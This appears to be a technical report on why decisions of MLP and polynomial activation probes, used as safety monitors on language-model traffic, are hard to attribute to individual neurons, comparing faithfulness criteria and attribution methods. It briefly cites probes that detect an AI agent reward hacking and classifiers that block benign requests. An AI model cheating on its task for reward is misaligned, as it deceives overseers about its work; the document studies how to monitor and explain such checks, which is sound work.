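# Why the decisions of MLP activation probes are hard to attribute to individual neurons

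## Activation probes and the question of which neurons decided

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a large language model computes internally while processing a text and turns them into a score for some property of that text, such as whether a user's request is harmful. The developer trains the probe on labelled examples and leaves the language model unchanged. Since the model computes those numbers anyway, running a probe adds very little computation, and AI companies now use probes to screen live traffic.

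Probes began as a research tool. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that between about 2016 and 2019, researchers used them to find out whether properties such as syntactic category or sentence length could be recovered from a given layer of a network. In 2019, Dalvi and colleagues also used a probe's weights to identify individual neurons that had learned a concept. This method assumes that the weights can be related to particular neurons, which can be done very directly for some probes but is much harder for others.

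### From a prompt to one vector

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, the model has a list of $D$ numbers, where $D$ is typically a few thousand. Each layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The residual-stream activation vector $h_t$ is the list for token $t$ at one chosen layer.

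A *neuron* here means one coordinate of the activation vector that the probe takes as input. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *Beyond Linear Probes*. This usage is slightly loose, because "neuron" often means a unit inside the language model's own feed-forward layers. Some probes also have internal units of their own, which this report calls *hidden units* rather than neurons.

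A prompt of $T$ tokens yields $T$ vectors, and a simple probe wants one. Mean pooling averages them coordinate by coordinate:

$$z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t$$

If neuron 7 has the values 1, 4 and 1 on a three-token prompt, then $z_7 = 2$, their mean. Oldfield and colleagues pool this way throughout. The drawback is that averaging dilutes the signal from a few informative tokens in a long prompt. Ten such tokens in a prompt of ten thousand get only a thousandth of the total weight.

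With a nonlinear probe, unlike a linear one, averaging the activations across tokens and then scoring the result can give a different score from scoring each token and then averaging. For example, if a probe returns a neuron's value when it is positive and zero otherwise, and that neuron is 3 and −3 on the two tokens of a prompt, averaging first gives a score of 0. Scoring first gives 3 and 0, which average to 1.5. Oldfield and colleagues feed the averaged vector to their nonlinear probes, while *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) defines its basic nonlinear probe to average the scores. Below, $z$ is the averaged activation vector.

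### Three kinds of probe

Every probe considered here maps $z$ to a single number $s$, the *logit*. The sigmoid function then turns the logit into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. A logit of 0 gives a probability of one half, 1.5 gives about 0.82, and −1.5 gives about 0.18. The operator picks a threshold and acts on any input that scores above it. The probes differ in how they compute $s$ from $z$.

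| Probe | Logit $s$ | Weights when $D = 5{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $w_0 + w \cdot z$ | 5,001 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | $w_{\text{out}} \cdot \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}} z + b)$ | 320,128 with 64 hidden units |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | $w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i + \sum_{i \le j} w_{ij} z_i z_j$ | 12,507,501 |

The linear probe has one weight per neuron plus a constant $w_0$.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe is a simple kind of neural network with a layer of hidden units between the neurons and the logit. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of all $D$ neurons, using its own row of weights in the matrix $W_{\text{in}}$. It then adds a constant and applies the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The logit is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs.

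The polynomial probe keeps the linear probe's terms and adds a weight for each product of two neurons, including a neuron's product with itself. Thousands of neurons give millions of products, too many to learn a separate weight for each in practice, so Oldfield and colleagues store the weights in a compressed form. Their version, the truncated polynomial classifier (TPC), also includes products of up to five neurons.

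### Splitting a linear logit

Suppose a model had only three neurons, and a linear probe with $w_0 = -0.6$ met the following activations.

| Neuron | Activation $z_i$ | Weight $w_i$ | Share $w_i z_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

The shares add up to 2.1. With the constant, the logit is 1.5 and the probability of harm is about 0.82. Neuron 1 would contribute 3.0 whatever neurons 2 and 3 did, and the other shares are independent in the same way. Setting neuron 1 to zero lowers the logit by exactly 3.0, to −1.5, which turns a fairly confident "harmful" into a fairly confident "harmless". The split is exact only for the logit. Because the sigmoid is nonlinear, the same 3.0 changes the probability a lot near the middle of the scale and hardly at all near the ends, which is a good reason to calculate the shares in logits.

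Mean pooling adds a second split for free. Since $z_i$ is itself an average over tokens, each share $w_i z_i$ is a sum of terms $w_i h_{t,i}/T$, one per token. So an operator with a linear probe can say how much neuron 1 contributed and also at which tokens it did so. (A token's activation already carries information from the tokens before it, so this locates where the signal sits in the text, which isn't always the word that caused it.)

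The other two probes take the same three activations. The polynomial probe adds a single product term, $0.5\,z_1 z_3$, to the linear probe. This term equals $0.5 \times 2.0 \times 0.5 = 0.5$, which raises the logit to 2.0. The increase can be attributed to neurons 1 and 3 together because their product has its own term in the formula.

Suppose the MLP probe has two hidden units. The first computes $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2) = 1$ and the second computes $\text{ReLU}(-z_1 + 2z_3) = 0$. With output weights of 1.5 and 3, the logit is 1.5, the same as the linear probe's. This logit is also a sum of terms, 1.5 and 0, but they are the contributions of the two hidden units. Neuron 1 is an input to both units and has no term of its own.

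Kramár and colleagues compute an MLP probe's logit by averaging its per-token scores, so the logit splits exactly across tokens. Averaging does not make it any easier to separate the contributions of individual neurons within each token.

### Why an operator would want the split

False alarms are the most practical reason to ask which neurons drove a probe's decision. In 2025, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, in which a wrong answer from the model could do real harm. Because a probe might rely on giveaway words, they trained a simple word-counting classifier on their roughly 8,000 synthetic examples and removed the ones it found easiest. Even so, the finished probe rated "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes. The neurons behind that score might be the same ones that fire on real emergencies, or a handful that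 respond to the word "emergency". With a linear probe, it takes a few minutes to check this by comparing each neuron's share of the score in the two cases. The comparison doesn't show what any of the neurons mean, but it narrows down where to look and helps identify which examples to add to the training set.

Spurious cues can also sit in a single token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear probe that Anthropic built to monitor conversations as they unfold. One token with an extremely high activation could make the probe flag an entire exchange, so during training the researchers average the logits over a sliding window of tokens. This works without identifying which neurons spiked. It suppresses brief spikes of any kind, but would do little about a misleading cue that persists over a whole paragraph.

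False alarms matter enough to affect how operators set their thresholds. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose theirs by minimising a weighted error in which wrongly flagging ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missing an attack. Anthropic acknowledged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that its classifiers would continue to block some benign requests out of caution. By November, early testing had recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The drop shows that Anthropic is working to reduce false alarms, a problem that attribution is supposed to help with. It doesn't measure how well anyone understands a probe, because the whole safeguard system decides what to block.

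Attribution also matters for accountability. A customer whose legitimate security work is blocked, or an auditor checking the monitor, may reasonably ask why the monitor made a decision. A list of each neuron's share of the score is at least the start of a better answer than "the score was 0.82."

### Probes in use

Much of the probing work that companies have described publicly uses linear probes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a second stage, where a probe and a separate language-model classifier evaluate them together. Over a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. The cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 also use a probe to screen everything, and a language-model classifier then decides on the escalated traffic, taking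 the probe's result into account. In such a design, an attribution for the probe explains why the system escalated an exchange, but only partly explains why the system blocked it.

Nonlinear probes have also seen some use. Kramár and colleagues compared linear, MLP and attention probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. An attention probe gives tokens different weights depending on the activations, and in their version each token's activations first pass through an MLP. One reason to use such designs is that their mean-pooled linear probe missed nearly every attack embedded in a very long prompt. But these designs make attribution harder at two points, because the activations determine both what each token contributes and how much weight it gets.

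Probes are also being used to detect a wider range of things. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect, in real time, when an AI agent is cheating on its task to collect a reward. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) uses probes to flag malicious inputs before an agent acts on them, with around a millionth of the computation that a separate language-model monitor would need. When probes need so little computation, there is little reason to leave them switched off, so there are more flags that someone may have to explain.

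### The claim, and an older worry about MLP probes

Oldfield and colleagues propose the polynomial probe as a way to get the flexibility of a nonlinear probe while still showing what contributed to the output, as a linear probe does. They claim that a polynomial probe, unlike an MLP probe, gives a direct way to trace exactly how much each combination of neurons contributed to the logit.

The difficulty of attributing an MLP probe's decisions to individual neurons is separate from a much older complaint, that MLP probes are too powerful. If a probe can learn to do the task by itself, its success is weak evidence about what the language model had worked out. In the best-known case, researchers trained a small language model on sequences of moves from the board game Othello, then tried to recover the board from its activations. When they labelled each square as black, white or empty, nonlinear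 probes succeeded and linear ones failed. Neel Nanda later found that linear probes work well if the labels are "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move. The model had represented ownership rather than colour, and the nonlinear probes had computed the colour themselves by combining ownership with whose turn it was.

That complaint is about what a probe's accuracy proves. Pimentel and colleagues responded in 2020 by proposing to judge accuracy relative to the probe's complexity, so that a simple probe's accuracy counts for more. An operator who only wants to catch harmful requests may not care whether the model or the probe did the computation, as long as the flags are right, but could still care a great deal about which neurons produced a particular flag.

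The older worry that a probe may compute something the model never represented also applies to polynomial probes. Let $a$ and $b$ each be 0 or 1, and suppose a model stores each in its own neuron but never computes whether they differ. No linear probe can recover that from $a$ and $b$, but an MLP probe can, and so can a degree-2 polynomial, since $a + b - 2ab$ equals 1 exactly when the two differ. The polynomial's weights would, however, show how it computed the answer: 1 on each neuron and −2 on their product.

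## What makes an attribution faithful

Oldfield and colleagues describe their polynomial probe's attributions as "mechanistically faithful", which comes close to saying that the probe's explicit weights explain its decisions. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. Nobody has a separate record of that process to check an explanation against, so researchers test for properties that a faithful explanation should have, and they disagree about which ones.

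Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that calling a method "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Many researchers once explained a network's output by its attention weights, which set how much it draws on each word, but later experiments cast doubt on this. A polynomial's weights should have to pass the same kind of test before researchers treat them as an explanation.

### Shares for neurons and for combinations

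Let $f(z)$ be the probe's logit for the activation vector $z$, and let the baseline $z'$ be a reference activation vector that represents the neurons being absent. An attribution divides the difference $f(z) - f(z')$ into shares. It can give a share $\phi_i$ to each neuron $i$, and it can also give a share $\phi_S$ to a set of neurons $S$ for the part of the difference that they produce jointly. The shares depend on the choice of baseline, which is zero in every example below.

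The polynomial probe from the earlier example computes

$$f(z) = -0.6 + 1.5z_1 + 0.5z_2 - 0.8z_3 + 0.5z_1z_3$$

With the same activations as before (2, −1 and 0.5), the probe's logit is 2.0, which is 2.6 above the baseline score. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 individually contribute 3.0, −0.5 and −0.4 to this difference, and neurons 1 and 3 jointly contribute another 0.5. An attribution to single neurons has no entry for the pair, so the 0.5 has to be assigned elsewhere.

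Four criteria matter most for probes. *Completeness* requires the shares to add up to $f(z) - f(z')$. The shares are therefore in logits, so a share of −0.5 means that the neuron accounts for a decrease of half a logit.

*Agreement with ablation* requires that setting neuron $i$ to its baseline, while leaving the others alone, lowers the score by its share $\phi_i$. A stricter version also requires that setting several neurons to baseline together lowers the score by the sum of their shares.

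A neuron that never affects the probe's score, whatever the other neurons do, should get zero credit. An explanation fitted to the data rather than to the probe can easily violate this rule, because a neuron with no influence on the probe may still correlate with harmful prompts.

Finally, the shares should follow a *fixed rule* across inputs. A linear probe multiplies neuron 1 by 1.5 on every prompt, so an operator who knows the neuron's effect on one prompt can predict it on the next. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a weaker version, in which similar inputs with similar outputs should get similar explanations. A related condition is that two MLP probes that give the same score on every possible input should get the same attribution, even if their hidden units are quite different. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023)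 calls this implementation invariance.

A linear probe's shares $w_i z_i$ meet all of these criteria at once.

### Where the criteria conflict

A single product term is enough to make the criteria conflict. Setting neuron 1 to zero in the polynomial probe lowers the logit by 3.5, because it removes both the neuron's own contribution of 3.0 and the pair's 0.5. The table compares the effects of ablating each neuron with a complete attribution that divides the pair's 0.5 equally between the two neurons.

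| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit when ablated alone | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Complete attribution, pair's share halved | 3.25 | −0.5 | −0.15 | 2.6 |

The ablation effects add up to 3.1 instead of 2.6 because they count the pair's 0.5 twice. An attribution to single neurons can match these ablations or be complete, but not both. Neuron 3 also has opposite signs in the two rows. On its own it lowers the logit by 0.4, but when neuron 1 is active, their product raises the logit by more than that.

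Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved a general version of this conflict in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. In their terms, an attribution method has sensitivity-$n$ if removing any set of $n$ features changes the score by the sum of their shares. With $n = 1$, this means that the shares agree with single ablations, and with $n$ equal to the number of features, it is completeness. Unless the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task, none of the five methods they studied has the property for every $n$, because one number per feature can't record what the features do together.

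They also showed the conflict on a network that classifies handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, single-pixel ablation gave little credit to the empty middle of the digit, while Integrated Gradients, a complete method defined below, gave it a lot. They then blanked out pixels in the order each method ranked them. The pixels that ablation ranked highest lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect. Their explanation is that no single pixel in the middle matters much, but many of them together do. On a shallow MLP that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed because the network behaved almost linearly. Some MLP probes may also be nearly linear, in which case the choice of criterion would make little practical difference.

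Other tests of faithfulness keep or delete the neurons that an explanation names as important, and these can also disagree. Suppose that $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1 and that

$$f = a + b - ab + 0.5c$$

Here either $a$ or $b$ adds 1 to the score, and having both adds nothing more. When all three neurons are on, the score is 1.5. In one explanation the most important neuron is $a$, and in another it is $c$. Keeping only $a$ preserves 1.0 of the score and keeping only $c$ preserves 0.5, so the first explanation does better on a test of *sufficiency*. But deleting $a$ changes nothing, since $b$ is still on, while deleting $c$ lowers the score by 0.5, so the second does better on a test of *comprehensiveness*.

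Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of three common tests (sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity) can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity measures the gap between the changes that an attribution predicts and those that occur when someone perturbs the input. Shanklin et al. argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves some choices open, and that people have to justify those choices by the explanation's purpose. This seems right for probes. An operator who wants to know whether a prompt would have passed without neuron 1 should use ablation, while an auditor who has to account for the whole score needs completeness.

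Completeness also conflicts with the strictest form of the fixed rule, in which each neuron's share depends only on its own activation. If such shares always added up to the score, the score would be a sum of one-neuron functions, with no interactions. So when a probe has interactions, at least one share in any complete set of single-neuron shares must depend on other neurons' activations. Giving shares to combinations of neurons avoids this problem. In the polynomial probe, for example, the share of the pair of neurons 1 and 3 is $0.5z_1z_3$ on every prompt, whatever neuron 2 does.

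A complete attribution may also fail to predict the effect of a small change. Consider two probes that each use a single neuron, $f(z) = z$ and $g(z) = 4z - 3z^2$. Both go from 0 to 1 as the neuron goes from 0 to 1, so a complete attribution gives the neuron a share of 1 in both cases. But raising the neuron slightly above 1 increases $f$ and decreases $g$. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general result about methods that are complete and that also treat each feature separately when the model has no interactions. For reasonably rich classes of models, someone using only such an attribution can't be sure of doing better than random guessing at whether raising a feature would raise the output. This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't apply to linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and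 running the model again, which is simple and takes little compute for a probe.

When two neurons are correlated, two training runs can produce equally accurate probes that rely on different neurons in the pair. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the attribution shares add up.

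### The probe, the language model and the reader

These criteria all concern the probe's score, and an attribution that meets them may still be wrong about the language model's behaviour. A probe reads activations without affecting them. Neuron 1 might add 3.0 to the probe's logit because it correlates with harmful prompts, yet have no influence on whether the model refuses the request. A neuron with zero weight in the probe might also be essential to the refusal. To test whether a neuron affects the refusal, a researcher has to change it inside the model and observe what the model writes.

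The same issue arises when researchers study a complicated model through a simpler stand-in. *DifFRACT* (2026) uses a stand-in for an image generator to graph how internal features influence one another. Experiments on the stand-in are bound to agree with the graph, since the graph came from it, so the paper also ablates features in the original generator and measures how closely the actual effects agree with the predicted ones. Such agreement isn't guaranteed. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports that most of the associations it tested between attributions and measured causal effects did not survive statistical correction.

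An operator who wants to explain a flag needs only an attribution that is faithful to the probe, because the probe raised the flag. Suppressing neuron 1 to make the model safer also requires evidence about the model.

A faithful attribution isn't necessarily legible to people. Oldfield and colleagues consider their classifier's attribution faithful, but acknowledge that its combinations of neurons are dense and hard for people to interpret. *GateWatch* (2026), which proposes a different kind of probe, argues more broadly that any probe on raw activations starts from inputs that people can't interpret.

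An explanation can also be useful to people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the explanations that looked sensible and make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise against testing faithfulness with human judgements of quality or improvements in users' performance.

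### Interactions by inclusion and exclusion

So far, the pair's share has come straight from a term in the polynomial's formula. An MLP probe has no such term, which might suggest that its neurons have no well-defined joint share. But there is a definition of interaction that doesn't depend on how someone writes the formula. Let $f(z_S)$ be the score when the neurons in $S$ keep their activations and all the others are at baseline. The interaction of two neurons is

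$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first}) - f(\text{second}) + f(\text{neither})$$

For neurons 1 and 3 of the polynomial probe, this is $2.5 - 2.4 - (-1.0) + (-0.6) = 0.5$, which matches the product term. The last term adds the baseline score back once, because subtracting the two single-neuron scores removes it twice.

The general version adds and subtracts the scores for every subset $T$ of $S$:

$$\phi_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|} f(z_T)$$

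This formula, where $|S|$ is the number of neurons in $S$, is the *Möbius transform*. For three neurons, it takes the score with all three active, subtracts the scores for the three pairs, adds the scores for the three single neurons and subtracts the baseline score. The result is the part of the score that appears only when all three are active together.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, proved that this is the only way to assign interactions to all sets of features that meets four conditions:

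- The interactions add up to $f(z) - f(z')$.
- A set has no interaction if it contains a feature that never affects the score.
- If a function has no interaction for a set, adding it to another function leaves that other function's interaction for the set unchanged.
- A set has no interaction if the score stays constant however its features vary, as long as all the other features are at baseline.

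The proof starts by comparing $f$ with a version that holds every feature outside $S$ at baseline. The two functions are identical whenever the outside features are at baseline, so by the last two conditions they have the same interaction for $S$. In the restricted version, the outside features have no effect, so only $S$ and its subsets can have nonzero interactions. If $S$ is a single feature, its interaction must be the whole change in score. If $S$ is a pair, its interaction is the change in score minus the interactions of its two single features. The same subtraction gives a unique interaction for each larger set.

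Given a baseline, every function therefore has exactly one decomposition into pure interactions. The interaction for a set of features depends only on those features, and it is zero whenever any of them is at baseline. For example, the function $bz_1^2 + c\sin z_2 + dz_1z_2^2$ splits into $bz_1^2$ for the first feature, $c\sin z_2$ for the second, and a joint part, $dz_1z_2^2$, even though it isn't a polynomial.

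The fourth condition matters most, and it is open to challenge. It makes sense only if the baseline represents the absence of a feature, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn accept that some models may have no such baseline. Some published methods break the condition. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) introduced Integrated Hessians, which applies Integrated Gradients to its own output. For the product $z_1z_2$ at (1, 1), it gives the pair 1/2 and each neuron 1/4. These shares are complete, but they credit each neuron with a separate effect that it doesn't have, since either neuron alone leaves the product at zero. The Möbius transform gives the whole product to the pair, which seems to fit the meaning of "joint" better.

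The theorem does not require $f$ to be a polynomial, so an MLP probe's interactions are also well defined. Four evaluations of the probe give the exact interaction between any two neurons. In the earlier MLP example, the hidden unit computes $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2)$, and with activations $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = -1$ the interaction is $1 - 2 - 0 + 0 = -1$.

The difficulty with an MLP must therefore be finding, listing and summarising its interactions. With 5,000 neurons there are $2^{5000}$ possible sets, a number with more than 1,500 digits. A degree-2 polynomial can have nonzero interactions only for single neurons and pairs, which cuts the list to about 12.5 million, but an MLP's formula doesn't limit the size of the sets that can interact. Checking even one large set by this definition takes a lot of computation, since a set of 20 neurons has about a million subsets.

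### Dividing a joint share among neurons

People often want a single number for each neuron, and there are several standard ways to get one. *Gradient times input* multiplies each activation by the slope of the score with respect to that neuron:

$$\phi_i = z_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}(z)$$

This is quick to compute, but it uses only the slope at the actual input. If the score has risen and then levelled off, the slope is zero and the neuron gets no credit for the rise.

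Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced *Integrated Gradients* in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) partly to fix this. The method averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (z_i - z'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\big(z' + t(z - z')\big)\,dt$$

All the neurons are at baseline at $t = 0$ and have their actual values at $t = 1$. The method is complete because the contributions along the line add up to the total change in the score.

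The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players. It switches the neurons from baseline to their actual values one at a time and records how much the score changes when neuron $i$ switches. The share is the average of that change over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(D - |S| - 1)!}{D!}\,\big[f(z_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(z_S)\big]$$

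Here $N$ is the set of all $D$ neurons, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the neurons in $S$ switch before neuron $i$ in a random order. The Shapley value divides each interaction in the Möbius transform equally among the neurons in that interaction.

The methods can disagree about even a very simple function, such as $f(z) = z_1^2z_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of zero. The score is 1, but it is zero if either neuron is at baseline, so the Möbius transform gives the whole 1 to the pair. Integrated gradients averages each neuron's slope along the straight line from the baseline, where both neurons equal $t$. The slope is $2t^2$ for neuron 1 and $t^2$ for neuron 2, so they get 2/3 and 1/3. The Shapley value gives each neuron 1/2, because the neuron that switches from baseline to its actual value second gets the whole 1, and each is second in half of the orders.

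| Method | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Ablation, one neuron at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Only the last two are complete, and there is a reasonable case for each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer Integrated Gradients for functions like this. It divides credit for a product in proportion to the exponents, so neuron 1 gets 100/101 of the credit for $z_1^{100}z_2$. They find the Shapley value's equal split intuitively wrong there because the function depends much more on $z_1$. The case for an equal split is that removing either neuron makes the product zero. The exponents also depend on how the model stores the information. If a neuron held $u = z_1^{100}$ instead, the same score would be $uz_2$, and Integrated Gradients would give 1/2 to each neuron.

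The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients both have uniqueness theorems, so having one doesn't show which method is more faithful. The Shapley value is the only method that is complete and linear, treats interchangeable neurons equally and gives no credit to neurons that have no effect on the scores it compares. After researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claim for Integrated Gradients, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved that it is the only method satisfying each of several other sets of conditions. They think it unlikely that one method is best for every purpose. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such method rests on assumptions, which people should report with the results. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was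 below 0.5.

For a degree-2 polynomial, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value always give the same attributions, because both assign a squared term to its one neuron and split a product of two different neurons equally between them. They can differ only when the polynomial has terms of degree 3 or higher, such as $z_1^2z_2$, which the classifier of Oldfield and colleagues can contain.

Even when the two methods agree, different activations can produce the same single-neuron shares. The earlier polynomial $a + b - 2ab$ gives a score of 0 whether $a$ and $b$ are both off or both on. When both are on, each neuron contributes 1 and the pair contributes −2. Both methods split the −2 equally between the neurons, so each neuron's share is zero, just as when both are off. Janizek and colleagues found the same result when they applied Integrated Gradients to a neural network that computes this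 function, and only the interaction between the two features distinguished the two cases.

When neurons interact, an individual neuron's contribution therefore has no single value, even if the share of every combination of neurons is exact. It depends on the convention chosen for dividing the joint shares among the neurons. This applies to polynomial probes as much as to MLPs.

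## How a polynomial probe divides its score among combinations of neurons

Once someone has fixed a baseline, the joint shares of sets of neurons need no further convention, and for a polynomial probe they come straight from its formula. Oldfield and colleagues write the logit of their truncated polynomial classifier (TPC) as

$$P(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i + \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, z_i z_j + \sum_{i,j,k} w_{ijk}\, z_i z_j z_k + \dots$$

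and continue up to products of five neurons. Each index runs over all $D$ neurons, so the double sum contains $z_1z_2$, $z_2z_1$ and $z_1^2$.

The number of weights grows very quickly with the polynomial's degree. Google's Gemma 3 27B, one of the four language models in the experiments, has 5,376 neurons in its residual stream.

| Degree | Weights in the formula above | Sets of that many different neurons | Numbers the TPC stores |
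|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,376 | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| 2 | 28.9 million | 14.4 million | 344,128 |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10¹¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 344,128 |
| 4 | 8.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 344,128 |
| 5 | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 × 10¹⁶ | 344,128 |

Counting each product once still leaves many coefficients. A polynomial of degree $\ell$ in $n$ variables has $\binom{n+\ell}{\ell}$ of them, and *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) concludes that unrestricted probes of high degree quickly become impractical. Even a degree-2 probe would have more than 14 million coefficients to learn, while WildGuardMix, the collection of harmful and harmless prompts that Oldfield and colleagues use, has about 87,000 training examples.

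### Powers of weighted sums

The TPC gets around this with a fact from school algebra, which is that the square of a weighted sum already contains every pair:

$$(u_1z_1 + u_2z_2)^2 = u_1^2z_1^2 + 2u_1u_2\,z_1z_2 + u_2^2z_2^2$$

With 5,376 neurons, the 5,376 weights inside one such square fix the coefficients of over 14 million products. A cube does the same for triples, and a fifth power for sets of five. A single power is very rigid, so the TPC adds up $R$ of them at each degree $k$, each multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda_r$ that may be negative:

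$$\sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r\,(z \cdot u_r)^k$$

This is the symmetric CP (canonical polyadic) form, and $R$ is its rank. Every degree has its own vectors $u_r$ and coefficients $\lambda_r$. Oldfield and colleagues use $R = 64$, so each degree above the first has 64 × 5,376 weights and 64 coefficients. The whole degree-5 probe has 1,381,889 parameters.

In the compressed polynomial, the weight of the pair $(i, j)$ is $\sum_r \lambda_r u_{ir} u_{jr}$, where $u_{ir}$ is the weight of neuron $i$ in component $r$. Training can't adjust one pair without affecting others, because any change to $u_{ir}$ changes the weight of nearly every pair that includes neuron $i$. Some degree-2 polynomials in 5,376 neurons need thousands of components, so a probe with 64 can't represent them. The attribution is still exact, because the compressed polynomial is the probe that scores the prompts and the formula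 gives its exact pair weights.

The form comes from *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (2022), in which Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan sought classifiers that people could read and that would scale to large datasets. They acknowledge that the rank a problem needs can be large in the worst case, and rely on correlations in real data to keep it small. In a model trained to distinguish 200 bird species, they found that the coefficients $\lambda_r$ fell off roughly exponentially. *Polynomial Networks and Factorization Machines* (2016) had already treated learning feature interactions as finding a low-rank symmetric tensor (a tensor is an array of weights with any number of indices).

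### Tying the weights of reordered products

Symmetry matters for attribution because individual weights can otherwise be misleading. Suppose a degree-2 probe had separate weights $w_{12} = 5$ and $w_{21} = -4$. Since $z_1z_2 = z_2z_1$, only the sum of the weights, 1, affects the score. An otherwise identical probe with 0.5 in both places would give the same score on every input, but someone who looked only at $w_{12}$ would conclude that the pair mattered ten times as much in the first probe.

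*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) explains that any matrix of pair weights splits into a symmetric part, which stays the same when the two indices are swapped, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign. The antisymmetric part adds nothing to the output, because its entries for $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ multiply the same product and cancel. In the example, the symmetric part has 0.5 in both places and the antisymmetric part has 4.5 and −4.5. The same holds for products of any fixed number of variables, where symmetric arrays of weights correspond one to one with polynomials.

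The ordinary CP form has a different vector for each position in the product, so it can give each ordering of the same neurons a different weight. Five different neurons have 120 orderings, so finding their joint weight means adding up 120 numbers. In the symmetric form all 120 are equal, which makes the joint weight easier to find and harder to misread. The symmetric form also needs only four large weight matrices for degrees 2 to 5, compared with fourteen for the ordinary form.

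Unlike the pair weights $w_{ij}$, the individual components are not unique. With both coefficients equal to 1, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ give $z_1^2 + z_2^2$. The vectors $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ give the same polynomial, although each of them mixes both neurons. It is therefore safer to explain the probe using the pair weights than by interpreting what a single component detects.

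### Training one degree at a time

Oldfield and colleagues first fit an ordinary linear probe. They then freeze its weights, add the degree-2 term, and train only the new $\lambda_r$ and $u_r$ so that the combined score best predicts the labels. They repeat this for each degree up to 5, freezing the earlier terms each time. Cutting the polynomial off at any degree therefore leaves a usable classifier. Dubey and colleagues had trained all the degrees together, which gives a good full polynomial, but when Oldfield and colleagues tried this, the versions cut off at a lower degree often classified badly.

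A neuron's linear share $w_iz_i$ is therefore the same at every truncation and in the original linear probe. An operator who moves from degree 1 to degree 2 keeps the old explanation and gets a list of corrections to it.

The division between degrees also partly reflects the order of training. The linear term is trained first, so it captures whatever it can predict alone, including effects that joint training might have assigned to products of activations. The shares still describe the trained probe correctly, but a small degree-2 share is weak evidence that interactions are unimportant in the data.

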